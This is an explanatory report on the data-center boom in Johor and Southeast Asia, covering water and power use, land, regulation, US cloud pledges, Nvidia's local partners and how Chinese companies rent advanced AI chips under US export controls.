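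Evaporating one liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center that produces 100 megawatts of heat would have to evaporate about 3.6 million liters a day to remove all of it. Operators also regularly drain some water to stop minerals building up, which would bring the total to about 4.5 million liters a day. By the same calculation, if all of Johor's operating capacity were cooled by evaporation, it would need about 50 million liters a day, enough for 250,000 people using 200 liters each.

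In late 2025 Johor announced a ban on its two most water-intensive classes of data center, which can need up to 50 million liters a day. Judging from the calculation above, a single project would have to be about as large as all of Johor's current capacity to evaporate that much, so very few proposals can be near that figure. The ban's effect depends on how much water a project can use before it falls into a prohibited class.

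Operators have chosen different ways to save drinking water. ZDATA told Reuters that its Johor data center uses only treated wastewater, which avoids competition with households but requires a suitable source nearby. NTT said that its data center will use closed-circuit cooling. That term can include systems that circulate liquid past the chips in a closed circuit but cool that liquid with an evaporative tower, which consumes water.

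Higher water tariffs alone would probably not change these choices. If water costs 5 ringgit per cubic meter and electricity 0.40 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site that evaporates 4.5 million liters a day would pay 22,500 ringgit a day for water and 960,000 for electricity. If sealed cooling raised its electricity use by 10%, the extra power would cost 96,000 ringgit a day, more than four times what the site would save on water. At those prices, an operator that only wanted to cut its bills would choose evaporation.

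Governments therefore have a reason to set direct limits as well as prices. Saidina (2026) reports in *Pembangunan pusat data harus berupaya pastikan bekalan air cukup* that Malaysia will not allow a new data center unless the company can secure enough water without harming household supply. But a strict water limit pushes operators toward cooling that uses more electricity and strains the grid further. Treated wastewater is attractive partly because it avoids this trade-off.

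### Land and neighbors

Johor has plenty of land for data centers. At the density of Princeton Digital's campus, about 5 megawatts per hectare, the state's operating capacity would fit on about 220 hectares. At that density and a price of $624 per square meter, land costs about $1.25 million per megawatt, around a seventh of the cost of construction.

Operators have fewer sites to choose from when they need land close to strong power lines, water and fiber-optic cables. In Iskandar Puteri, this has put data centers and their transmission towers close to homes. Mustaffa and colleagues at The Straits Times used maps and satellite images to count more than 200 towers around the area. About one in five had apparently gone up since late 2025, although the newspaper could not tell how many of them served data centers.

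One finance manager paid about 1 million ringgit for a terraced house in Eco Botanic, an upscale estate near TM Nxera's site. She put it up for sale after the pylons appeared and had only two inquiries in six months. Samuel Tan, a local property consultant, said homes beside or facing high-voltage pylons can lose a significant share of potential buyers. TM Nxera declined to comment, and Tenaga did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

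The effect of data centers is hard to separate from that of Johor's housing glut. The state had 4,222 completed homes and 9,946 serviced apartments unsold in the first half of 2026, the most in Malaysia, and the finance manager herself called the local market "too saturated". Some residents worry about the health effects of power lines. Scientific evidence does not establish a risk at the distances involved, but buyers who believe there is one can still lower a home's price.

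Noise and dust affect residents more directly. In early 2026, people in two Iskandar Puteri townships, Nusantara Prima and Nusa Bayu, objected to construction at a nearby data-center site. Chris Howard of the property firm JLL told Reuters that data centers have "high abstract support" because people want fast digital services, but that local communities receive them much less favorably. JLL estimates that 57% of projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025. Residents' objections and problems with grid connections and equipment contributed to the delays.

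Objections could shift some investment elsewhere. Nicholas Tuan, a director at the property firm Savills, told Reuters he was already seeing more interest in Thailand, where developers are building larger campuses. He also said Johor remained among the region's most stable locations for infrastructure, government support and resources.

### What a new project must show

Both the state and the federal government have tightened their conditions, but some of the measures are still only plans.

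| Authority | Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Johor | No projects in the two most water-intensive classes | Announced in late 2025 |
| Johor | A plan for sourcing electricity, increasingly with renewable energy | Applies to new projects |
| Federal | Proof of access to power and water before a grid connection | Applies to new projects |
| Federal | Meeting promised energy and water efficiency, or losing investment incentives | Government statement to parliament in December |
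| Federal | A data-center law covering energy, water and local benefit | Bill due before the cabinet in 2027 |

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim responded to public concerns in November by saying that strict environmental conditions were already in place, according to The Star's *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Anwar* (2026). How strict they are in practice depends on what happens to operators that break them. Refusing a grid connection is a powerful sanction because a data center cannot run without one, but the government can use it only before the site opens.

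After that, the main penalty is financial. Operators that miss their efficiency commitments cannot claim investment incentives, as The Star's *Data centres must meet efficiency commitments or lose out on incentives* (2026) reports. This should influence companies that count on tax relief, but it would matter less to an operator whose tenant pays enough to make the site profitable without it. Singapore's new law, by comparison, can make similar commitments conditions of an operator's license.

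The planned Malaysian law could close that gap. The economy ministry says the bill will address energy and water use and ensure that investments benefit the domestic digital economy, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the trade minister has also said the government is considering a law to monitor data centers' operations, including their use of advanced AI chips.

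### Jobs and local benefit

Data centers have added to Malaysia's economic growth. The Department of Statistics Malaysia (2026) said they contributed significantly to investment and construction in late 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, construction grew 6.5% and services 5.9%, partly because of demand for data centers, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Critics mainly complain that little of the money stays in the country. Ng Sze Han, who oversees investment for the state government of Selangor, which surrounds Kuala Lumpur, told Reuters that data centers "have delivered limited spillover to the local economy". In April 2026 Malaysia's opposition Socialist Party criticized a 1.75-billion-ringgit project in Selangor as favoring corporations over communities.

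The cost of an AI data center supports Ng's point. At the density in the example above, each megawatt of supply runs about 380 chips. At $30,000 each, these would cost more than $11 million, compared with about $8.5 million to build the data center. Malaysia imports the chips, so buying them raises investment and imports by the same amount and adds nothing directly to gross domestic product. The local gain comes from construction, electricity sales, rent, taxes and wages. MIDA projected that data centers would contribute 14.1 billion ringgit to the economy in 2025, less than a tenth of the information and communication investment that Malaysia approved that year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since an approval can cover several years of spending, but the contribution is much smaller than the investment totals might suggest.

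Official job figures usually cover much more than data centers, so it is hard to tell how many Malaysians work in them. The previous trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said that digital investments had created 105,486 job opportunities between 2021 and mid-2025, according to Newswav's *Nation charts strong 3rd-quarter momentum as investment and trade surge into 2026*. Data centers made up most of the promised investment, but they need few permanent staff for their cost, so their share of the jobs was probably much smaller. Investments in all sectors that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026 should create 99,030 jobs, or one for every 2.2 million ringgit, according to Business Today's *Malaysia's Approved Investment Up 11% To RM218 Billion, 99,030 Jobs Created* (2026).

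Selangor has responded by requiring 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems. Malaysian firms can plausibly supply much of the cooling equipment and construction, but not Nvidia's chips, so the requirement would be very hard to meet if it applied to the whole cost of an AI cluster. Johor has concentrated on power and water instead, and its easiest local gains may come from charging enough for them to cover the cost of expanding supply.

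## US cloud companies and Nvidia's partners in the region

The four main American cloud companies have pledged about $60 billion for data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, more than half of it for Malaysia. Most of what they had opened by late 2026 provided ordinary cloud services to local businesses and governments. The region's largest known AI site belongs to DayOne, and an American company may own the chips there and rent them to a Chinese company.

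### Pledges and openings

Cloud companies group their data centers into regions, each serving one country or metropolitan area. A region usually has several availability zones with separate power and cooling, so a fault in one doesn't stop the others.

| Company and country | Pledge | Period | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Malaysia | $2.2 billion | Announced May 2024 | Kuala Lumpur region open since May 2025, Johor region still to open |
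| Microsoft, Singapore | $5.5 billion | 2025–2029 | Expands existing services |
| Microsoft, Indonesia | $1.7 billion | Announced 2024 | Region open since May 2025 |
| Microsoft, Thailand | Over $1 billion | 2026–2028 | Region in development |
| Amazon, Singapore | $9 billion | Announced May 2024 | Expands existing region |
| Amazon, Malaysia | $6.2 billion | To 2038 | Region open since August 2024 |
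| Amazon, Indonesia | $5 billion | 15 years | Region open since December 2021 |
| Amazon, Thailand | $5 billion | 15 years | Region open since January 2025 |
| Google, Malaysia | $17 billion | $2 billion announced in 2024, $15 billion for 2027–2028 | Most spending still to come |
| Oracle, Malaysia | Over $6.5 billion | Announced October 2024 | No schedule given at the announcement |

The total also includes $1 billion that Google announced for Thailand in 2024, according to MHI Spectra's *Powering Southeast Asia's data center boom*.

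These sums cover very different periods. Google's new investment, reported in The Express Tribune's *Google unveils $15 billion data centre investment in Malaysia* (2026), averages $7.5 billion a year, while Amazon's Malaysian pledge averages less than $500 million. Some pledges also include running costs. Microsoft says its Thai investment will pay for "ongoing operations" as well as infrastructure, and CRN Asia's *Microsoft makes billion-dollar investments in Thailand and Singapore* describes the Singapore pledge the same way.

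Microsoft's Indonesian project had the clearest setback. In April 2025, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pulls Back on Data Centers From Chicago to Jakarta* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that the company had halted talks about sites in several countries, including Indonesia, or delayed their development. According to The Edge Malaysia's *Microsoft pulls back on data centres from Chicago to Jakarta*, a Microsoft spokesperson in Jakarta said the Indonesian cloud region would open on time but did not address the pause on parts of the project. The region opened that May, and Microsoft says more than 100 organizations use it.

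In November 2025, Microsoft announced a cloud region in Johor that it expects to become its largest in Southeast Asia. A year later, it had not set a firm opening date, according to *Microsoft plans second Malaysia cloud region in Johor Bahru* (Rojas, 2026). Oracle gave no timeframe or specifics when it announced its Malaysian plan, as The Edge Singapore noted at the time.

Google has started to arrange electricity for its Malaysian sites. It promised to add more than 1 gigawatt of clean energy to the grid, and on November 30, 2026, it signed a memorandum with Tenaga on new renewable plants. The memorandum includes no capacity figure, cost or date, according to Voltgrid News' *Google, TNB Sign Malaysia Clean Power MoU After $15B Data Center Pledge* (2026).

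### Ordinary cloud or AI training?

Companies rarely say how much of an investment pledge will pay for AI training. An ordinary cloud region needs several zones near its customers and many kinds of servers. A training site puts tens of thousands of advanced AI chips in one place because the chips constantly exchange data. It doesn't need separate zones, since developers can restart a failed job from a saved copy. Microsoft describes its new regions as "AI-ready", but the term doesn't specify how many of these chips they hold.

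Malaysian policy gives companies a reason to use the label "AI data center" loosely, because it can help them get a permit. Prime Minister Anwar said in February 2026 that the government had been limiting approvals for non-AI data centers for one to two years, while AI projects kept their priority, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026).

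The size of a pledge is a better clue. The research group Epoch AI estimates the cost and computing power of large AI sites from satellite images and company disclosures. Its page on DayOne's main Johor campus, Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), puts the cost at $17.9 billion for 473 megawatts of IT power, including the chips, or about $38 million per megawatt. At that price the pledges for Malaysia would pay for the following:

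- Google's $15 billion: about 400 megawatts
- Oracle's $6.5 billion: about 170 megawatts
- Microsoft's $2.2 billion: about 58 megawatts, spread over two regions

Google's pledge is large enough for a major AI campus, and its own AI chips probably cost it less than Nvidia's would. Microsoft's pledge is too small for such a campus. Yet *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) names both companies as the drivers of Malaysia's next wave of AI capacity. Microsoft will either spend far more than it has pledged or lease buildings, and an investment pledge may leave out the rent.

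### Why American companies build there

Cloud companies build ordinary cloud regions to serve local customers. Banks and government agencies often want their data to stay in the country, sometimes because regulators require it. An Oracle executive told Reuters that a Malaysian region would let such customers stop relying on services based abroad, according to CGTN (2024). Oracle's nearest regions were then in Singapore. Microsoft's early Malaysian customers include the national oil company, Petronas, and the payments firm TNG Digital. Once the Johor region opens, these customers will be able to keep a backup in a second Malaysian location.

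Demand for hundreds of megawatts of AI chips comes from companies with users all over the world, not from these customers. Those companies have become less particular about location. Before ChatGPT, being close to users gave data centers an enormous advantage for many services, as Fortune reported in 2025, but AI training depends much less on distance.

Cheap power is a weaker attraction than it used to be. Yeoh Seok Hong, managing director of the Malaysian utility group YTL Power, told Khoo of The Star in August 2026 that data centers pay about 0.60 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.40 for other industrial users. The data center rate is roughly 15 US cents, more than large industrial users pay in much of the United States. Johor is still cheaper than Singapore, but electricity prices wouldn't lead an American company to choose Johor over Texas.

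Speed matters more. YTL has cut its construction time in Johor from 24 months to 12, according to *YTL Data Centre* (Teh, 2026), a report by the Malaysian investment bank Kenanga. Yeoh says that customers want data centers "like, yesterday" and that developers' difficulties in other countries send business to Malaysia. He has an interest in saying so because he has space to lease, but vacancy rates support him. In mid-2026, only 0.7% of rentable data center space in Johor was vacant, compared with 4.9% in Singapore and more than 20% in Jakarta and Bangkok.

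### Nvidia and YTL

Nvidia has entered the region mainly through local partners, which buy its chips and rent out the computing power. The partners pay for most of the hardware and find the customers. Nvidia supplies system designs, software and a certification that helps the partners win business.

YTL is the main Malaysian example. In March 2024 it formed a subsidiary, YTL AI Cloud, to deploy and manage a supercomputer with Nvidia's latest chips, according to The Star's *YTL AI Cloud to deploy advanced supercomputer* (2024). The machine would run on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's platform for renting out its AI systems. YTL also owns the site, a 1,640-acre campus in Kulai, and YTL Power International (2024) promised to power the computer from a 500-megawatt solar plant there. YTL therefore both operates the data center and rents out computing power. It apparently owns the chips too, since it counts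 the AI equipment among its own investments.

The intended customers were largely Malaysian. The system was running by late 2025, and YTL said it would host AI services for the government and citizens, according to EdgeProp's *YTL Power completes first Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor*. YTL itself uses computing power for Ilmu, its Malaysian language model, and for a digital bank with about 1.4 million customers. Yeoh calls this "sovereign AI", meaning systems under Malaysian law that don't depend entirely on American or Chinese platforms.

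#### What YTL delivered

The AI part of the project has turned out much smaller than planned. In December 2024, YTL was planning 100 megawatts of AI capacity, although The Star's *YTL Power's fate hinges on data centre growth* (2024) warned that tight chip supply could make this difficult. By November 2025, The Star's *YTL Power's DC business to boost earnings growth* (2025) described a 20-megawatt AI facility. Teh visited the campus in June 2026 and reported that only 7.5 of its 298 contracted megawatts had Nvidia-partnered AI equipment. At the density of Nvidia's GB200 racks, 7.5 megawatts would run about 3,700 chips, compared with about 50,000 for the planned 100 megawatts.

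The two later figures don't necessarily conflict, since 20 megawatts may be the building's capacity and 7.5 the part YTL has filled. The delay in starting was small. In March 2025, Bernama's *YTL AI Cloud To Lead The Adoption Of Latest NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* reported that YTL expected to launch its first GB200 service early in the third quarter, and the company announced completion a few months after that.

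YTL's spending is harder to explain if it has so few chips. Yeoh said in late 2025 that the company had invested 10 billion ringgit ($2.38 billion), half in data centers and half in AI, including Ilmu, according to W.Media's *YTL Power completes Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor*. At $30,000 each, the AI half would buy nearly 40,000 chips, about ten times as many as 7.5 megawatts can run. YTL may have counted orders for future delivery, or spent heavily on things other than chips. Teh later gave a lower figure for spending on the campus, 8.2 billion ringgit, so the two totals must cover different things.

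Yeoh said the speed of further expansion would depend heavily on how quickly the Malaysian government adopted AI. This is a serious constraint for a company that has to buy its chips before it has customers, because chips lose value quickly as faster ones appear, though the building that houses them can serve several generations.

YTL has become mainly a landlord. The other 290 megawatts, more than 97% of its contracted capacity, are for tenants who bring their own servers. Yeoh says that leases with hyperscalers last five to 15 years and that some will earn about twice the original investment. YTL generally does not name these tenants, but according to one press report, Alibaba has servers in a YTL building.

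Teh expects YTL's campus to reach about 600 megawatts by the end of 2027 but warns that the company is starting construction before signing tenants for all of that capacity. Yeoh told Khoo that YTL had built about 500 megawatts and had tenants for 300. The 500 probably includes buildings that are not yet running, because Teh counted just 188 megawatts in operation in June. Yeoh wants up to 2,000 megawatts within five years, but he expects to sign only about 200 megawatts of new contracts a year, which would bring the contracted total to 1,300 by then.

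#### Partners in Singapore

Nvidia's partners in Singapore sell more widely across borders. Bitdeer AI, part of a Nasdaq-listed group best known for bitcoin mining, announced from Singapore in January 2026 that it had launched GB200 systems in Malaysia. The company describes them as part of a global AI cloud for demanding customers, without YTL's emphasis on national control (Bitdeer, 2026). Singtel, another Nvidia partner, is closer to YTL's model because it already serves businesses and government agencies at home, as does Indosat, Nvidia's telecommunications partner in Indonesia.

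For US export controls, a partner's customers matter more than its location. A partner that sells mainly to its own government has little reason to look for business in China, but one that has bought thousands of chips for an international market needs customers to use them, and Chinese companies are among the largest available.

### Why Washington trusts American owners more

US rules have tended to treat data centers with American owners as less risky. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule made exceptions for approved companies, which suited hyperscalers, and the November 2026 rule on remote access includes an exemption for US-headquartered companies.

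The argument for this treatment is that the US can enforce its rules more easily against American companies. If chips disappear from a Microsoft data center in Johor, US investigators can demand records from the company's headquarters, fine it and prosecute its employees. A hyperscaler that diverted chips would risk its American business, including government contracts, for the resale value of some servers. A small compute-rental firm in Kuala Lumpur may have few assets outside its chips, and US authorities would need Malaysian help to inspect it. An American owner can also cut off a customer as soon as the US government orders it to.

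These arguments are strong for diversion, in which someone moves the chips to a forbidden user, but weaker for remote access, because an honest American owner can still rent computing power to a Chinese customer. Oracle, the leading example, has worked with DayOne to serve ByteDance, according to BeBeez. MHI Spectra describes the multibillion-dollar deal as a reported driver of Johor's growth. US rules still generally permitted such rentals in April 2026, as Epoch AI noted.

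### Who uses the region's AI capacity

Chinese companies probably used between half and four-fifths of Johor's AI capacity in late 2026. This estimate is rough because cloud providers don't publish their customers' nationalities. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese rentals worldwide provide the computing power of anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100 chips.

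DayOne's Nusajaya campus matters most to any estimate for Johor. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 584,000 H100-equivalents, but about half of that comes from four buildings that were unfinished in the latest satellite image, from March 2026. Epoch assumes they were running by October. Without them, the campus has 240 megawatts and 282,000 H100-equivalents.

If half of Johor's other operating capacity also runs AI, Nusajaya has between 35% and 60% of the state's AI capacity. The lower figure leaves out the four newer buildings. At 55%, and with Chinese companies using half of the AI capacity elsewhere in Johor, the result depends heavily on who uses this one campus:

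| Chinese companies' share of Nusajaya | Their share of Johor's AI capacity |
|---|---|
| All | About 78% |
| Half | 50% |
| None | About 23% |

The last case is unlikely, given DayOne's work with Oracle for ByteDance, although BeBeez doesn't say which campus serves ByteDance. Epoch AI lists the owner of Nusajaya's chips as unknown and cautions that satellite images may not be enough to establish who owns or uses a site's chips.

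Counting chips by owner rather than by user would give American companies a larger share, because the headquarters rule means most Chinese companies rent chips instead of owning them. If Oracle owned all of Nusajaya's chips and ByteDance rented them all, a count by owner would classify the whole campus as American even though its only user was Chinese.

DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, which BeBeez describes as a subsidiary of the data-center company Chindata, together had 61% of Malaysia's built data-center capacity in December 2024. Both have Chinese roots but can lease to anyone, so their share doesn't show who uses that capacity. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent report 37 availability zones in Southeast Asia, compared with 30 for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Wire China, but it adds that not all of the Chinese services there can run AI.

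Even less is known about the rest of the region. Epoch AI's overview of 99 large AI data centers worldwide includes only two in Southeast Asia, Nusajaya and another DayOne campus in Johor. American companies may have many AI chips spread across their cloud regions in Singapore and elsewhere, but no public source gives their number.

Nusajaya alone could be important to China's AI industry. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including those they rent abroad, with a plausible range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If they used the whole campus, its capacity at Epoch's full estimate would equal about a fifth of the 2.8 million.

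The American share should grow if Google carries out its plan. Another 400 megawatts for Google's own services and non-Chinese customers would be nearly as much as Epoch's full estimate for Nusajaya. Adding it to Johor's present AI capacity would reduce the Chinese share to between a third and a half, even if no Chinese customer left.

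## How Chinese companies rent computing power in Malaysia

A Chinese company that wants thousands of advanced AI chips in Malaysia usually signs a contract with a compute-rental firm, which then raises the money, buys the servers and finds a building for them. A small customer can instead rent a few chips by the hour from whatever a cloud company has free.

### From contract to cluster

A large rental typically goes through five steps:

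1. The Chinese company commits to renting a fixed amount of computing power for a set period.
2. The compute-rental firm uses that commitment to raise money from banks or investors.
3. It orders servers, and a server maker delivers them to Malaysia.
4. It places them in an operator's building and pays for space, power and cooling.
5. The Chinese company's engineers log in, load their programs and data, and use the machines much as if they owned them.

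*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a small deal of this kind. A fund signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers and installed them in a Malaysian data center. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, invested $5 million in January 2025. He told the newspaper that the fund had promised returns and persuaded him to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

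The operator often borrows too, against a separate lease. Developers sign long leases with large customers and borrow against the expected rent to fund construction (황 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). Syndicated loans, which several banks share, have raised $48 billion for Southeast Asian data centers since 2023 (Garcia Herrero 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). Banks from the region are the largest known lenders, with 31%, compared with 12% for Chinese banks.

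One Chinese customer can therefore support two sets of debt. If the customer leaves, the operator still has a building that another tenant could use, but the rental firm has chips that lose value every year. After the US published its November 2026 rule on remote access, four loans worth $7.8 billion for projects with Chinese tenants were delayed, faced extra reviews or lacked lenders, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Bloomberg reported no cancellations.

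### What Chinese customers do with the chips

Training worries US officials most because the customer keeps the model even if the US later ends the rental. A customer can train a model in a few months on a large cluster, then copy it to China and run it on other chips.

Serving a finished model to users takes computing power every day, so the customer depends on the rental for as long as the service runs. Some of this demand would exist in Southeast Asia even without US controls, because a company with millions of users outside China has good reasons to serve them from data centers outside China.

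Social media and shopping apps also need servers to store videos, process orders and choose what each user sees next. Most of this work can run on ordinary servers, but the systems that recommend videos or products sometimes use advanced AI chips, though probably fewer than chatbots and other AI services do. ChinaTalk estimates that China's AI workloads keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100 chips running continuously, about 30,000 of them for recommendation systems. The recommendation figure excludes training and is one of the less certain parts of the estimate.

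Until November 2026, US rules on renting mostly did not depend on these differences. The main exception was a warning BIS issued in May 2025, when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Huang and Lin report that BIS told US companies to take steps to prevent customers from using American chips to train Chinese AI models. The license requirement behind that warning covered only cases where the supplier knew that a model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

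The November 2026 rule makes a clearer distinction by conditionally exempting commercial recommendation systems, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). A data center that mainly serves a Chinese shopping app therefore faces less legal risk than one that trains models for a Chinese AI developer. But a customer can use the same chips to recommend videos one month and train a model the next. An owner that rents out whole servers may not know which its customer is doing.

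### ByteDance's capacity

ByteDance appears to be the largest Chinese user of data centers in Malaysia. It gets capacity there through operators such as DayOne and through companies that own AI servers.

DayOne earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance, according to 황. Its two largest customers together provided 84.3%. DayOne and Bridge Data Centres hold 35% of the capacity of Southeast Asia's ten largest operators, and Garcia Herrero says both are tied to China mainly through ByteDance.

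DayOne's revenue is a poor measure of how many AI chips ByteDance uses. ByteDance can own ordinary servers in Johor without a US license and use them for TikTok, but the headquarters rule gives it a strong reason to rent advanced AI chips from another company, such as Oracle. If that company leases the data center space, DayOne would record the rent under that company's name, even if ByteDance used every chip.

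ByteDance has also taken out a large loan, reportedly to finance data centers in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero reports that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion of it, or 64%, which implies a total of nearly $30 billion. Since ByteDance can't freely buy the chips, the money would have to go largely toward buildings, ordinary equipment and rental payments.

#### The Aolani cluster

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a compute-rental firm, on a much larger supply of chips in Malaysia. The plan was for about 500 Nvidia GB200 racks containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips. The server maker Aivres would supply the racks, and Aolani would own and operate them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Reuters reported that the plan would likely cost more than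 $2.5 billion.

These chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the 2026 easing of US controls on China did not cover, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. ByteDance planned to use the cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide, so it would probably both train and serve models there.

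Aolani started in late 2023 and has a holding company in the Cayman Islands. It has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. When the Journal reported its plan for a new cluster, Aolani was operating about $100 million worth of hardware. The cluster would cost 25 times as much, and Tom's Hardware said it was unclear who was paying for it.

A rough calculation shows why Aolani would need a long commitment from its customer:

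- **Hardware:** $2.5 billion spread over five years is $500 million a year, before interest.
- **Electricity:** 36,000 chips need a supply of about 95 megawatts. At Malaysia's data-center rate of roughly 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $125 million a year at full power.
- **Cost per chip:** the two together come to about $2 for each hour that a chip runs, if all the chips run without a break. Rent, staff, interest and profit would be extra.

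The hardware would cost four times as much as the electricity, and Aolani would have to pay for it whether or not anyone used the chips. A year without a tenant would leave Aolani with a hardware bill five times the value of all the equipment it previously operated.

Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they would provide around 90,000 H100-equivalents, almost a third of the lower estimate for DayOne's Nusajaya campus. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200 chips in Indonesia.

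These figures describe a plan. The Journal's sources said initial payments had gone through, but that doesn't establish how many racks arrived. Any that haven't arrived may now be held up. An industry insider told Yicai Global in late November that Nvidia had temporarily suspended server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand because of the new US rule (*SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026).

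Other Chinese companies have made similar arrangements. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL site in Johor. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that Chinese developers have also negotiated to rent systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East with Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Renting can therefore give Chinese companies access to newer chips than they could legally buy at home.

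### Training data on hard drives

In a smaller case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025 with hard drives containing 80 terabytes of training data, according to Huang and Lin. Their employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips, which would be about 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight.

The engineers used the data to train a model on the servers. They later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

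The engineers flew the data out of China because they thought sending it over the internet could take months. Sending 80 terabytes would take about a week at a steady gigabit per second and nearly eleven weeks at a tenth of that speed, so they must have expected a slow connection. Before the trip, they spent more than eight weeks in China optimizing the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be hard once the data had left.

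The developer had used the same data center in July 2024 through a Singapore subsidiary. Later that year, Nvidia and its vendors began checking the end users of their chips more strictly, and the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. Both sides thought this might attract less scrutiny. The request suggests they doubted either that the deal was legal or that Nvidia would tolerate it.

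The Malaysian government said it was checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). The US Commerce Department did not answer the Journal's request for comment. Asia Times later wrote that, according to the Journal, the trip did not appear to break any law. Huang and Lin wrote more cautiously in their own article that the layers of intermediaries between Nvidia and its Chinese users make it unclear whether anyone is violating US rules or guidance.

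### What companies and officials said about the law

Nvidia defended the ByteDance plan. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the export rules deliberately allow companies to run such data centers in countries the controls don't cover. Nvidia also said that its operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before the partner can receive Nvidia products. The company argued that if American companies couldn't supply these clouds, foreign competitors would win the business across Asia.

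Aolani told Reuters that it follows export rules and that its data centers will serve many customers, according to Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*. Having many customers matters legally because a cluster built around one Chinese tenant is the hardest to treat as an ordinary rental. The Journal reported that ByteDance would get access to about 36,000 chips, the whole planned cluster. Other customers would have to use Aolani's existing machines or later additions, unless ByteDance took less than reported.

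ByteDance is not on the Entity List, so supplying a firm that serves it did not automatically raise a legal problem. Tom's Hardware also wrote that BIS was "on board" with the plan, but quoted no official.

Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that this kind of access was "something we were consistently concerned about". She said the AI Diffusion Rule would have made foreign buyers accept security conditions that could have barred Chinese companies from using the chips.

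The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, agrees that the rentals were legal under US law at the time. It argues that BIS could already have restricted them by attaching conditions to chip exports, but probably held back because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. Chinese companies could also legally rent from data centers in the United States. Carnegie thinks they mostly preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

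### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies rent about one million H100-equivalents abroad, according to the best estimate. It comes from a ChinaTalk comparison of rented computing power with the chips that companies hold in China.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
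| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Legally purchased foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |

By these figures, Chinese companies hold about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, and renting adds 57% to that, so rented chips make up 36% of the total. If the home figure is right, the rented share could be from 25% to 50%.

ChinaTalk estimated the amount of rented computing power with a simulation that repeatedly picks a random value from a plausible range for each cluster and adds the values up. The ranges came from press reports, tender documents and known projects. The ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor was the largest source of uncertainty, while a few sites, such as one used by the Chinese company INF Tech, had confirmed chip counts. ChinaTalk then added an allowance for undiscovered rentals, so the accuracy of the final range depends on its judgment about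 how much is missing.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* instead sets lower and upper limits on how much Chinese companies rent. The lower limit, 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from journalists' reports and company statements. The upper limit starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Removing the capacity that leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers reduces that to 9 million. This is the most that Chinese companies could conceivably have rented, but the paper considers the real amount likely to be near 670,000.

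The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the rented share of China's computing power lower, at 23% in 2026, though that share could reach 32% in 2027, according to Garcia Herrero. She adds that two-thirds of Chinese companies' overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. Two-thirds of ChinaTalk's central estimate would be about 680,000 H100-equivalents in the region.

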